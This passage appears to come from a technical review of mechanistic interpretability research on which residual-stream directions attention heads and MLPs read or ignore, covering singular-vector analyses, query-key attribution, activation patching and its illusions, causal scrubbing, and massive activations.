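Researchers do not know the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If each feature a head uses lies along its own singular vector, only a few singular vectors should account for the head's attention to a particular token. They compared the score of the attended token with the average score of the others, which removes anything that all the tokens share. This difference splits into one contribution for each singular value σ_k:

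σ_k (x_t · u_k)(v_k · Δ)

Here x_t is the current token's residual vector, u_k and v_k are the singular vectors for σ_k, and Δ is the attended token's residual vector minus the average of the others.

They applied this to Pythia-160M on a sentence like the one about Mary and John at the shop. Earlier research had identified 12 heads involved in this task. By the end of training, one to four of each head's 64 singular directions were typically enough to reach the full difference in scores. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this concentration, so a few large singular values alone do not explain it. In GPT-2, tested on 128 such sentences, most heads also needed only a small number of directions.

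The count can make a head look simpler than it is, because contributions can be negative. Suppose four directions contribute 5, 4, −3 and −4, for a total of 2. The first alone exceeds the total, so the count is one, even though all four have large effects. The researchers also chose heads already known to matter for the task, and some of these showed much less concentration than others.

In several of the Pythia heads, the largest contributions came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. This is a serious problem for approximate null spaces, which would discard these directions first. Here too, large activations can make up for a small singular value, because the attention score multiplies it by both how far the current token lies along u_k and how much the attended token differs from the others along v_k.

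The study does not report whether these directions would fall below any threshold in use, but it gives a reason to measure a direction's contribution on real text before treating it as null. Sanyal and colleagues do this when they rank pairs of directions by both gain and variation.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Singular vectors are at most 64 perpendicular directions per head in these models, and features need not line up with them. Another approach starts from a list of features and calculates how much each pair adds to a score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this query-key attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual vectors of the current and the attended token as sums of features with strengths a_i and b_j. The score then becomes

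Σ a_i b_j (f_iᵀ B f_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

If the model normalises the residual vectors first, the researchers replace the normaliser with a linear approximation at the current input. Every term is a connection weight multiplied by the strengths of its two features, so a term is zero if either feature is absent from the text. This removes interference between features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues say they analysed individual texts in this way mainly to avoid interference weights.

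Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one text, the narrator loves visiting "Aunt Mary Sue", and the model has to continue a later mention of "Aunt Mary". Some heads attend from the later "Mary" to the earlier "Sue" because two separate pairs of features match. A feature for "Mary" at the later token matches a feature for "the token after Mary" at "Sue", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle matches the same feature at "Sue". Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little to the attention score. The null space of the query or key projection doesn't show this, because the heads read both features in each mixed pair.

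The researchers tested a simpler example, in which the model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier mention of her. They selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads and reduced the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where it entered these heads' attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change this many heads, probably because others compensated. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

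The method explains scores, not attention weights, so softmax may cancel a large term. A researcher also still has to look for important negative terms by hand. The results also depend on the autoencoder, since anything it fails to reconstruct ends up in the error terms.

A bilinear dictionary avoids part of this problem by learning features specifically for attention, with one list for queries and another for keys. Training adjusts both lists until their products reproduce the head's attention pattern, so variation that softmax discards has no influence on them. A second step gives each pair of features a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the pair's contribution, and penalises large masks. Pairs that the head does not need end up with masks near zero, even if the projections read both features strongly.

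Masks show what a head ignores more directly than null spaces do, but only for the text used to train the masks. They can also mislead. Turner and colleagues cite research by Drori, which found that even in models trained to have mostly zero weights, small, interpretable circuits can misrepresent how the model computes its answer.

### When several heads share a function

Interference also makes it harder to analyze heads separately. If the 12 value projections in a layer of GPT-2 small together covered the whole residual stream without overlapping, a feature spread evenly over the heads would have a null occupancy of 91.7 percent in each, the same as the average for a random direction. Examining the heads one by one would not reveal that the layer reads this feature.

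#### Replacing heads with smaller units

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the overlap of functions across heads attention superposition. To separate these functions, they trained a replacement for each attention layer that predicts the layer's output with thousands of small units. Each unit reads its value from a single direction and writes to a single direction in the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of each layer, and only 64 were active at any token.

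About a quarter of the units corresponded to functions spread over several of the original heads. One unit predicts "you" when the current phrase has appeared before and was followed by "you". Two heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to this unit, so analyzing either head alone would give an incomplete account of how the layer copies "you".

In Llama-3.1-8B, He et al. found units that each carry only partial information about a number. Given "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the final token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Each unit is insensitive to many changes in the number (the first two don't distinguish 36 from 35), but together they identify it exactly.

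The units are less independent on the query and key side. Groups of 64 units in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama share query and key matrices of the original size, because the replacement became much less accurate with smaller matrices. This may mean that one attention function needs several query and key dimensions. Most of the units stayed inactive, and the replacement only approximates the original layer, so a direction that no unit reads may still matter to the model.

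#### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's own weight matrices instead of training a replacement. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They train the pieces so that removing any combination of those not needed for a given input leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. To make this test demanding, they search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

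The decomposed model has 67 million parameters, a width of 768 and six heads per layer. In its second attention layer, the decomposition used only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, compared with 226 value pieces. A query matrix for the whole layer can have rank 768, but if the decomposition is accurate, the layer needs at most 15 directions to form its queries, and far more of the residual stream is unused on the query side than the exact null space suggests.

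Every query and key piece had weight in more than one head. The largest query piece and the largest key piece, both active at nearly every token, together produce attention to recent tokens. This effect is strongest in one head, which gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, but it appears in others too. Removing the largest query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this attention.

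The pieces are less certain than the result of this experiment. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from a different random starting point, the directions that the pieces read in one run had an average cosine of about 0.52 with their closest matches in the other, compared with 0.13 before training. The two runs agreed more than chance would predict but did not find the same set of pieces.

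Since several heads attend to the previous token, the researchers asked whether they also take the same information from it. They compared the heads' Gram matrices,

M = (W_O W_V)ᵀ (W_O W_V)

The similarity of heads a and b is

tr(M_a M_b) / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the read subspaces are at right angles and 1 if the heads read the same directions in the same proportions. Two random heads of this size have an expected similarity of 128/897, or about 0.14.

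This comparison gives equal weight to directions that carry information and directions along which the residual vectors never vary. The researchers therefore multiplied W_O W_V by the main axes of variation in the residual vectors, each scaled by how much the vectors vary along it, before calculating M. This weighting can raise the similarity between two random heads, because the data may be concentrated in a few directions that both heads read. No simple formula gives the new baseline, so the researchers estimated it by simulating random matrices with the same weighting.

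The heads' read subspaces were about as similar to one another as those of random heads, or slightly less. The subspace of the head that attended most to the previous token was the least similar to those of some other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence weak, but it suggests the heads share a rule for where to attend while taking different information from that position. A feature of the previous token that lies in one head's value null space may therefore still reach the current token through another head in the same layer.

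## How can a claim of indifference be tested by intervention?

To test whether a head ignores a feature, a researcher can change the feature inside the model and watch the head. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give such claims an exact form that applies to any computation ψ, including a whole attention head. The behavioural null space of ψ on a set of inputs X contains every direction v for which

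ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

The directions that don't affect a single matrix's output form its null space, which is the same for every input. Because of softmax and the normaliser, the directions that don't affect an attention head's output depend on the input X, so a test supports a claim of indifference only for inputs like the ones tested.

### Patching the null part and the read part

Take two sentences that differ only in tense. Let x be the vector that enters one of the head's projections W at some token of the present-tense sentence, and y the vector at the same token of the past-tense one. With N as the projector onto the null space of W, the researcher runs the present-tense sentence again with three different replacements for x:

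null patch: x + N(y − x)
read patch: x + (I − N)(y − x)
full patch: y

After each run, the researcher compares the projection's output, the attention scores, the attention weights and the head's output with their original values. The table shows the projection's output for the toy matrix with rows (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) when a change of tense adds (0.8, 0.5, −0.6, 0) to the vector.

| Patch | Vector | Output |
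|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Null | (1.8, 1, 0.4, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Read | (1, 1.5, 1, 1) | (7, 3) |
| Full | (1.8, 1.5, 0.4, 1) | (7, 3) |

When the null space is exact, W N = 0, so the null patch cannot change the output. If the output changes, the code has a bug, such as a normalisation layer that the researcher forgot to merge. The null patch is a real test of indifference when the null space is only approximate, because a large component along a direction with small gain can still change the output.

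The read patch directly tests the claim of indifference. In the toy example, the patch changes the output even though the tense change has a null occupancy of 0.8. If the query changes but the attention weights don't, the head reads the feature but doesn't use it on these inputs.

Each patch should enter only one projection of one head, while everything else in the model receives the original vector. A patch to the residual stream would also reach every later component. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore, and found none, not even one in the null space of all the later query projections. For keys, it helps to patch one token at a time as well as all tokens together, because softmax removes any change that raises every score equally.

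### Controls

A near-zero effect means little unless the same experiment could have detected a larger one. Random changes of the same length as y − x provide a baseline. If a change of tense moves the head's scores as much as random changes do, the head isn't especially insensitive to tense.

When an intervention is compared with a random control, the two changes must be the same size. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a fitted direction from the residual stream at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could have restored it if it had been removed at only one. Derailed responses, the behaviour under study, fell from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 test items and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses. This suggests that the fitted direction matters, but a residual vector usually has only a small component along a random direction,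 so removing that direction also changes the vector less.

Patched values should come from real inputs, but Grant and colleagues point out that some published experiments instead multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Even values from real inputs can combine into a vector unlike any the model produces. Suppose a model's vectors fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate swaps eventually produce vectors outside the data for nearly every shape of data, and they measured this effect for three common types of intervention.

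A patch can move an activation away from the values it normally takes. This cannot affect the projection if the shift lies inside the null space, but a shift elsewhere can make a harmless-looking patch misleading. In one small network, a patch leaves the predicted class at A as long as a separate context value stays below 0.75. Above that, the patched network predicts class C, but without the patch, it does so only above 1.25. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss the change, so null results need to be checked across varied contexts.

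Because of the normaliser, the test needs two runs, one with the divisor frozen and one with it recomputed. If the toy model uses RMSNorm and we apply the null patch before it, the output stays at (7, 2) when the divisor is frozen but shrinks to about (6.0, 1.7) when it is recomputed.

### How a patch can create an effect

Many experiments don't patch the null and read parts separately. Instead, they choose a single unit direction v and move x along it until its component matches that of y:

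x + (v · y − v · x) v

An intervention can produce an effect that the model itself never produces. The effect comes from combining two kinds of direction that Makelov and colleagues distinguish: causally disconnected directions, which no later component reads, and dormant directions, which could change the output but hardly vary between inputs.

Let n be a disconnected unit direction that varies with the feature, and m a dormant one at right angles to it. Consider the mixture v = (n + m)/√2. Since m · x and m · y are equal, the size of the patch depends only on n, but the patch moves the vector along both directions. The output becomes

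W x + ½ [n · (y − x)] W m

The disconnected direction determines how far the vector moves, and the dormant direction turns that movement into an effect. For example, let W = (0, 5), x = (−1, 0) and y = (1, 0). The first coordinate is the disconnected direction, because it varies but W gives it zero weight. The second is the dormant direction, because W gives it a weight of 5 but it is always zero.

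| Direction patched | Patched vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), disconnected | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1), dormant | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2, the mixture | (0, 1) | 5 |
| Both dimensions, the full patch | (1, 0) | 0 |

The effect of a mixture at angle α to n is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the direction with the strongest effect is biased towards equal mixtures. The null and read patches avoid this problem because they change each part only by the amount it differs between the two real inputs.

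### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences such as the one about Mary and John at the shop. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this position to choose the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups, but earlier research found that it contributed little to the task.

They looked for a direction carrying the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer as intended. They ran DAS separately on the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP and on the residual stream after that layer. They also calculated the residual direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name,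 measured as the difference between the two names' logits. A fall above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
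| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Calculated attention direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, whereas replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened it. Removing the direction's null part eliminated most of the patch's effect, although patching the null part alone did nothing. The null part and the rest of the direction were nearly equal in length, as the algebra predicts for an optimal mixture.

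The null space here belongs to the MLP's output matrix rather than to an attention projection. That matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 dimensions, so its null space contains at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of similar size, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the direction does not reflect anything the MLP learned. The researchers expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

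The residual direction did much better on this test. The researchers defined its null part by stacking the query projections of the three later heads that matter most for the task, which gives a read subspace of 192 dimensions. Null occupancy with respect to this subspace is about 17 percent for the learned direction and about 4 percent for the calculated attention direction, compared with 75 percent for a random direction. The learned and calculated directions have a cosine of 0.78. The null part of the learned direction still had a small effect, possibly through other heads that read it.

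Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every earlier contribution at that token has to pass through it. No signal can therefore bypass the patch and compete with it, as one does when the patch is in the MLP.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the term "illusion". It mainly argues that the vectors a model produces need not be at right angles to a later component's null space. Natural variation in these vectors usually includes a null part, so a direction that describes the variation correctly will have one too. The toy tense change is an example. A large null part is therefore not enough to reject a direction.

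They illustrate this with an example network from Makelov and colleagues. It copies a number c into the hidden vector (c, 0, c) and computes the output with the weights (0, 2, 1). The third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Its null part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its read part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the read part changes it to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full change, so the supposedly faithful direction fails the test.

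That result depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, divides the effect by the squared length, 0.2, and restores all of it, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger. With rescaling, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. Either way, the test cannot identify the faithful direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles, so this network cannot be used to settle the dispute.

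Wu and colleagues also criticise the measurements. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a probability falling from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50 percent in the logit difference. Percentages can mislead in this way, but the model's usual odds in this task are about 33 to 1. A 46.7 percent fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 or 7 to 1, a considerable change even though the most likely name stays the same.

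Counting changed predictions is a poor test of indifference, as their own experiments show. A direction trained on the combined attention output of layer 8 changed about 48 percent of predictions, but directions trained on each head separately changed none. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 reduced the combined result most, so these heads contribute. A test of a single head should therefore measure scores and logits, which can reveal contributions too small to change a prediction.

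The criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction found this way may simply make the model return the other prompt's answer. The indirect-object experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

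### When part of a vector does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when a patched direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector. Let Δ = y − x, and let w be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the vector. For small changes, a full patch changes the output by w · Δ, and a patch along a unit direction d changes it by

(w · d)(d · Δ)

These effects add up to w · Δ over any complete set of perpendicular directions. One direction can exceed the total only if the others together push the output back. The largest possible effect is

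½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

and it occurs halfway between w and Δ. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the full patch has an effect of 1 and the best direction an effect of 1.207, while the direction at right angles to it contributes −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, the full patch does nothing but the best direction still has an effect of ½. This is the combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction again.

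Whether a method finds such a direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, even after the effect exceeds what the model would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the final residual vector, where a full patch has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, cross-entropy DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly could exceed it. The median effect in each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the full patch. When they changed only the objective, to the squared difference from the full patch's effect, DAS typically ended within 3 percent of that effect.

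In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than the full patch at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. When the researchers patched a verb in one film review at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the full patch produced 9 percent of the effect of replacing the whole input, and DAS produced 86 percent. Freezing the attention weights after the patch removed most of the DAS effect. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58 percent of DAS's total excess over the full patch.

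A learned direction can make an indifferent head appear sensitive. Suppose the gradient of a head's score for some token has length 2, and a feature changes that token's vector by 6 units at right angles to the gradient. The head's score does not respond to the feature, but patching the direction halfway between the gradient and the feature's change raises the score by 6. If the other scores stay the same, the token's attention weight rises from 1 percent to about 80 percent.

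The controls should therefore include a full patch. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but full patches had no significant positive effect, even when they were combined with a patch to another part of the sentence. The upper limit of the 95 percent interval for the full-patch effect was typically 0.1 percent of the effect of replacing the whole input. A limit this low supports a claim of indifference better than a nonsignificant result alone.

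The comparison measures only the size of an effect, and a direction can produce an effect of the right size for the wrong reason. A direction whose effect exceeds that of the full patch is not necessarily wrong, either. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole residual vector, at 140.7 against 123.6 percent. A full patch can also show no net effect when the model does read a feature, because the model could read it by two routes whose effects cancel. Only patches to the separate routes would then reveal the reading.

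#### How often do hidden pathways matter?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt. They could then switch these pathways off to check which interventions had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successful interventions relied on the planted pathways when those pathways drove neurons outside their normal range. The patched vectors in successes that relied on a planted pathway were often closer to natural vectors than those in genuine successes, so checking that a patch looks natural is not enough to rule out such reliance.

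Liu and Chen found that in GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range. This need not conflict with Tanyel and Ayvaz's results, because Liu and Chen checked only MLP neurons at the final token, while much of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured ran through attention. The check also missed nearly all planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range. Because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, their low figure is weak evidence about directions inside an MLP.

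### Tests that start from whole inputs

The patches above require a direction for the feature. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts instead from a hypothesis about what each part of the model depends on. The method replaces each part's activation with one from a randomly chosen input that matches the original on the features that matter under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a head's values depend on the noun but not on the tense, the replacement values can come from any sentence with the same noun, whatever its tense. A clear rise in the model's loss counts against the hypothesis.

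This method tests indifference to many features at once, including ones the researcher didn't think to list. But an incorrect hypothesis can still pass. If the researcher wrongly lists tense as relevant, the method keeps tense fixed and can't show that the head ignores it. Errors can also cancel in the average loss. Turner and colleagues found many connections in a trained model that make predictions worse, so scrambling them could offset the damage from scrambling something useful.

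Researchers disagree about whether causal scrubbing keeps a model's activations within their normal range. Liu and Chen describe the resampling as a way to do so, while Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately go outside that range. Each resampled activation comes from a real input, but activations from several inputs may form a combination that no single input would produce.

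InversionView, which Huang, Panwar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids artificial states. It trains a decoder to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation as a given input at a chosen point in the model. The researcher looks at what these inputs have in common. If they include both past-tense and present-tense sentences, the activation does not reliably distinguish tense. InversionView extends the idea of a null space from a single matrix to everything the model computes up to the chosen point.

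Researchers can check every generated input by running it through the original model, so a match is reliable evidence. Failing to find a match is weaker evidence, because the decoder may have missed one. The result also depends on how close two activations must be to count as the same. A difference small enough to be ignored could still matter if a later layer amplifies it.

### Are unused directions unread?

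In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) took the opposite approach and wrote new signals into a model. He trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and reports that it uses only about a quarter of the residual stream's width, the same quarter at every depth. Two added components could therefore pass a signal along a random direction that nothing else in the model was oriented to read. In one test, an added attention head marked a token and an added MLP neuron two layers later read the mark. Together they made an edit take effect only where that token had appeared earlier in the text.

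The free dimensions could be unread, meaning the other components cannot respond to them, or merely unoccupied, meaning the model normally writes little there. Either could be true if two added components can send a signal through these dimensions. Wang uses "potential connectivity" for components whose weights line up, whether or not any input uses the connection. Unoccupied directions that a head can read provide this kind of connection.

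The matrix shapes allow every head to read only within the occupied quarter of the residual stream, 192 of 768 dimensions, but they also allow heads to read beyond it. If all heads read only within the same quarter, two heads would share about a third of their read directions on average. Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average of 12 percent in the released GPT-2 small, so its heads must read well beyond any single quarter. This is only indirect evidence that the free dimensions in Oskin's model are readable, because that is a different model with the same architecture and the overlap measure ignores gains. A random direction also has, on average, a quarter of its squared length inside the occupied part.

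One could test whether the existing heads ignore the free dimensions by writing a signal of ordinary size into them, leaving out the added reader, and measuring whether the heads' queries, keys and values change. Removing the dimensions would not answer the question, because they are nearly empty and removing them would change little even if every head could read them.

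## Do models learn not to read massive activations?

Massive activations are very large coordinates found mostly at the first token. In the four models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained, the value and query projections give these coordinates less weight than almost any others. The weights are still well above zero, and it is less clear that low weights are what allows massive activations to persist.

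### The puzzle

A massive activation that appears in an early layer usually stays in the residual stream through most of the model. Any later layer could remove it by writing a value of the opposite sign. A layer might fail to do this because its output matrix cannot write to the coordinate, or because its input matrices do not read the coordinate, so its output cannot depend on the size of the value there. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that layers write to massive coordinates but barely read them, which they call read-blindness.

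They trained three Llama-style models, with 135 million, 1.28 billion and 2.56 billion parameters, and a Qwen3-style model with 1.7 billion. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens, far fewer than are used for released models. They counted a coordinate as massive if its value at any token in any layer exceeded five times the median size of the coordinates there. Each model had 5 to 10 massive coordinates, and the peak value was 280 in the smallest model and between 2,230 and 3,920 in the others.

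The published rule must leave out part of the procedure. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 18 percent of values exceed twice the median size. A threshold of two should therefore select more than 300 of the 1.28-billion-parameter model's 2,048 coordinates at a single token, but it selected only 15 in total. The researchers may have averaged over tokens first. The discrepancy matters little for the main result, which becomes stronger at stricter thresholds.

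### Comparing massive with other coordinates

For each coordinate and each type of matrix, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took the highest erasure score in any layer. They then paired every massive coordinate with every other coordinate and counted how often the massive one scored higher. The separation is 1 if the massive coordinate always scores higher, 0 if it does so half the time and −1 if it never does. They made the same comparison with null occupancy. The table gives the range over the four models, and its third column shows the erasure scores converted into squared weights, as a share of the average coordinate's.

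| Matrix | Erasure score | Squared weight | Separation, erasure | Separation, null occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.70 to 0.78 | 28% to 43% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Query | 0.63 to 0.66 | 52% to 59% | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Key | 0.53 to 0.59 | 69% to 89% | 0.11 to 0.31 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| MLP inputs | 0.59 to 0.66 | 52% to 69% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Attention output | 0.49 to 0.51 | 96% to 104% | −0.82 to −0.15 | −0.71 to −0.11 |
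| MLP output | 0.49 | 104% | −0.88 to −0.46 | −0.84 to −0.16 |

The value and query projections and the MLP's input matrices separate the two groups almost perfectly. The key projection barely separates them on the erasure score but separates them strongly on null occupancy.

The output matrices give massive coordinates about average weight, so layers can write to them. On held-out text, both attention layers and MLPs added larger values to massive coordinates than to most others. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, these additions tended to have the same sign as the value already there. Massive coordinates still had larger values than most others after normalisation, so the normaliser does not hide them.

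### How little do the projections read?

The value projection's score of 0.75 in the 1.28-billion-parameter model corresponds to a third of the average squared weight, or 58 percent of the typical gain. For each coordinate, the score comes from the layer that reads it least, and it pools heads that may differ widely.

At a threshold of 20, only the four most extreme coordinates remain in this model. Their value score rises to 0.86, which corresponds to 16 percent of the average squared weight and 40 percent of the typical gain. Their key score falls to 0.52, about the same as for ordinary coordinates.

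Even with these low gains, the value projections still read the coordinate where it is massive. After RMSNorm, the coordinates of a 2,048-dimensional vector have a typical size of 1, but one that dominates the vector can reach √2048, or about 45. At 58 percent of the typical gain, it still moves the value vectors about 26 times as far as a typical coordinate does.

#### The missing normalisation gains

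Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compute their scores from the projection matrices alone and don't mention merging in the normaliser's learned gains, so the scores probably understate how much the projections ignore massive activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model and found lower gains on larger coordinates. In the layer where the massive activation was largest, the gain on its coordinate was 0.69, compared with a median of about 1.25 over ordinary coordinates.

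If the 1.28-billion-parameter model had the same gains, merging them would multiply the relative squared weights by (0.69/1.25)², or about 0.3. The value projection's share would fall from 33 to 10 percent, and its erasure score would rise to 0.91. The key projection's score would rise from 0.55 to 0.80, so it would hardly look like an exception. Settling this requires the four models' own gains.

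#### The scale of null occupancy

The researchers may have rescaled the published null occupancies, which would explain why an orthogonal matrix scores 0.50 instead of 0. If they divided the share of each coordinate that lies outside the approximate null space by the average share, and then applied the formula for the erasure score, an orthogonal matrix would score exactly 0.50. A coordinate that a matrix reads slightly more than average would score 0.49, which also appears in their results. This is a guess, because the paper does not describe such a step. This rescaling would hardly affect the separations, because they depend only on which coordinates score higher.

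### Late layers do cancel massive activations

Late layers do cancel massive activations, although the puzzle assumes that no layer does. Cancedda saw this in LLaMa2 models, and Sun and colleagues traced it to particular blocks. They counted each attention layer and each MLP as a block, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Block 4 introduces the massive activations, and block 62 writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign. All seven Llama and Qwen models in their comparison cancel massive activations near the end. The remaining question is why the layers between introduction and cancellation don't cancel them.

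Sun and colleagues trace the activations to MLPs that act as amplifiers. These MLPs multiply two linear readings of their input, so their output to a massive coordinate k is approximately

λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the normalised residual vector, s is a trigger direction and λ_k is a large gain. Doubling a token's component along s quadruples the output. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text and push it toward s. More than 98 percent of each model's vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely anywhere else. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

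Mukhopadhyay and colleagues confirmed that massive coordinates have unusually strong amplifiers, with a separation of 0.98 on λ_k. In Llama 2 7B, the massive coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, but in the 1.28-billion-parameter model, their trigger directions had a typical cosine of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for ordinary coordinates.

The amplifier also shows why persistence does not follow from read-blindness. An MLP can write to a coordinate without reading it, because s can point elsewhere. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, only 3.1 percent of the squared length of a typical amplifier direction lay in the massive coordinates. Since massive activations have nearly the same values in every text, an MLP with low weight on the massive coordinates could still cancel them by recognising the first token along some other direction and writing a fixed correction.

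#### What massive activations do for attention

Sun and colleagues suggest that the middle layers use massive activations. A vector with one coordinate equal to 1,000 and 4,095 equal to 1 has a length of about 1,002, so RMSNorm turns the large coordinate into 63.9 and the others into 0.06. The differences between tokens with the same massive coordinate almost disappear, and the attention heads receive nearly the same vector for each of them.

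A constant vector gives a constant key. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions, and that in heads with a sink, the queries of other tokens point toward those keys. The key projection therefore has to read the massive coordinates along at least a few directions. This may explain why these coordinates have high null occupancy but an ordinary erasure score in the key projection, since a coordinate with a few strong directions and many weak ones would have both. Neither study tests this explanation.

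Sinks also depend on the head dimension, because a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different head dimensions, the share of heads with a sink rose steadily from 4.1 percent at dimension 8 to 46.0 percent at dimension 128. Sinks were therefore most common in the models whose key projections had the smallest null spaces.

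An extra normaliser at the output of each block cut the peak activation from 3,818 to 520, but 44.7 percent of heads still had an attention sink.

### Forcing the projections to read

If massive activations persist because layers don't read them, forcing the layers to read them should weaken the activations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues retrained the 1.28-billion-parameter model in three versions. In the first, the stacked value matrix was a fixed random orthogonal matrix. In the second, it was trained but kept orthogonal. In the third, the MLP's input matrices were orthogonal and fixed. The table shows the results, with erasure scores in the last four columns.

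| Version | Perplexity | Massive coordinates | Peak activation | Value | Query | Key | MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.21 | 10 | 2,270 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Value fixed | 14.67 | 7 | 2,080 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Value orthogonal | 14.24 | 10 | 2,120 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| MLP inputs fixed | 13.67 | 11 | 681 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Forcing the value projection to give every coordinate equal weight lowered the peak activation by only 7 or 8 percent, so massive activations do not require low weight in this projection.

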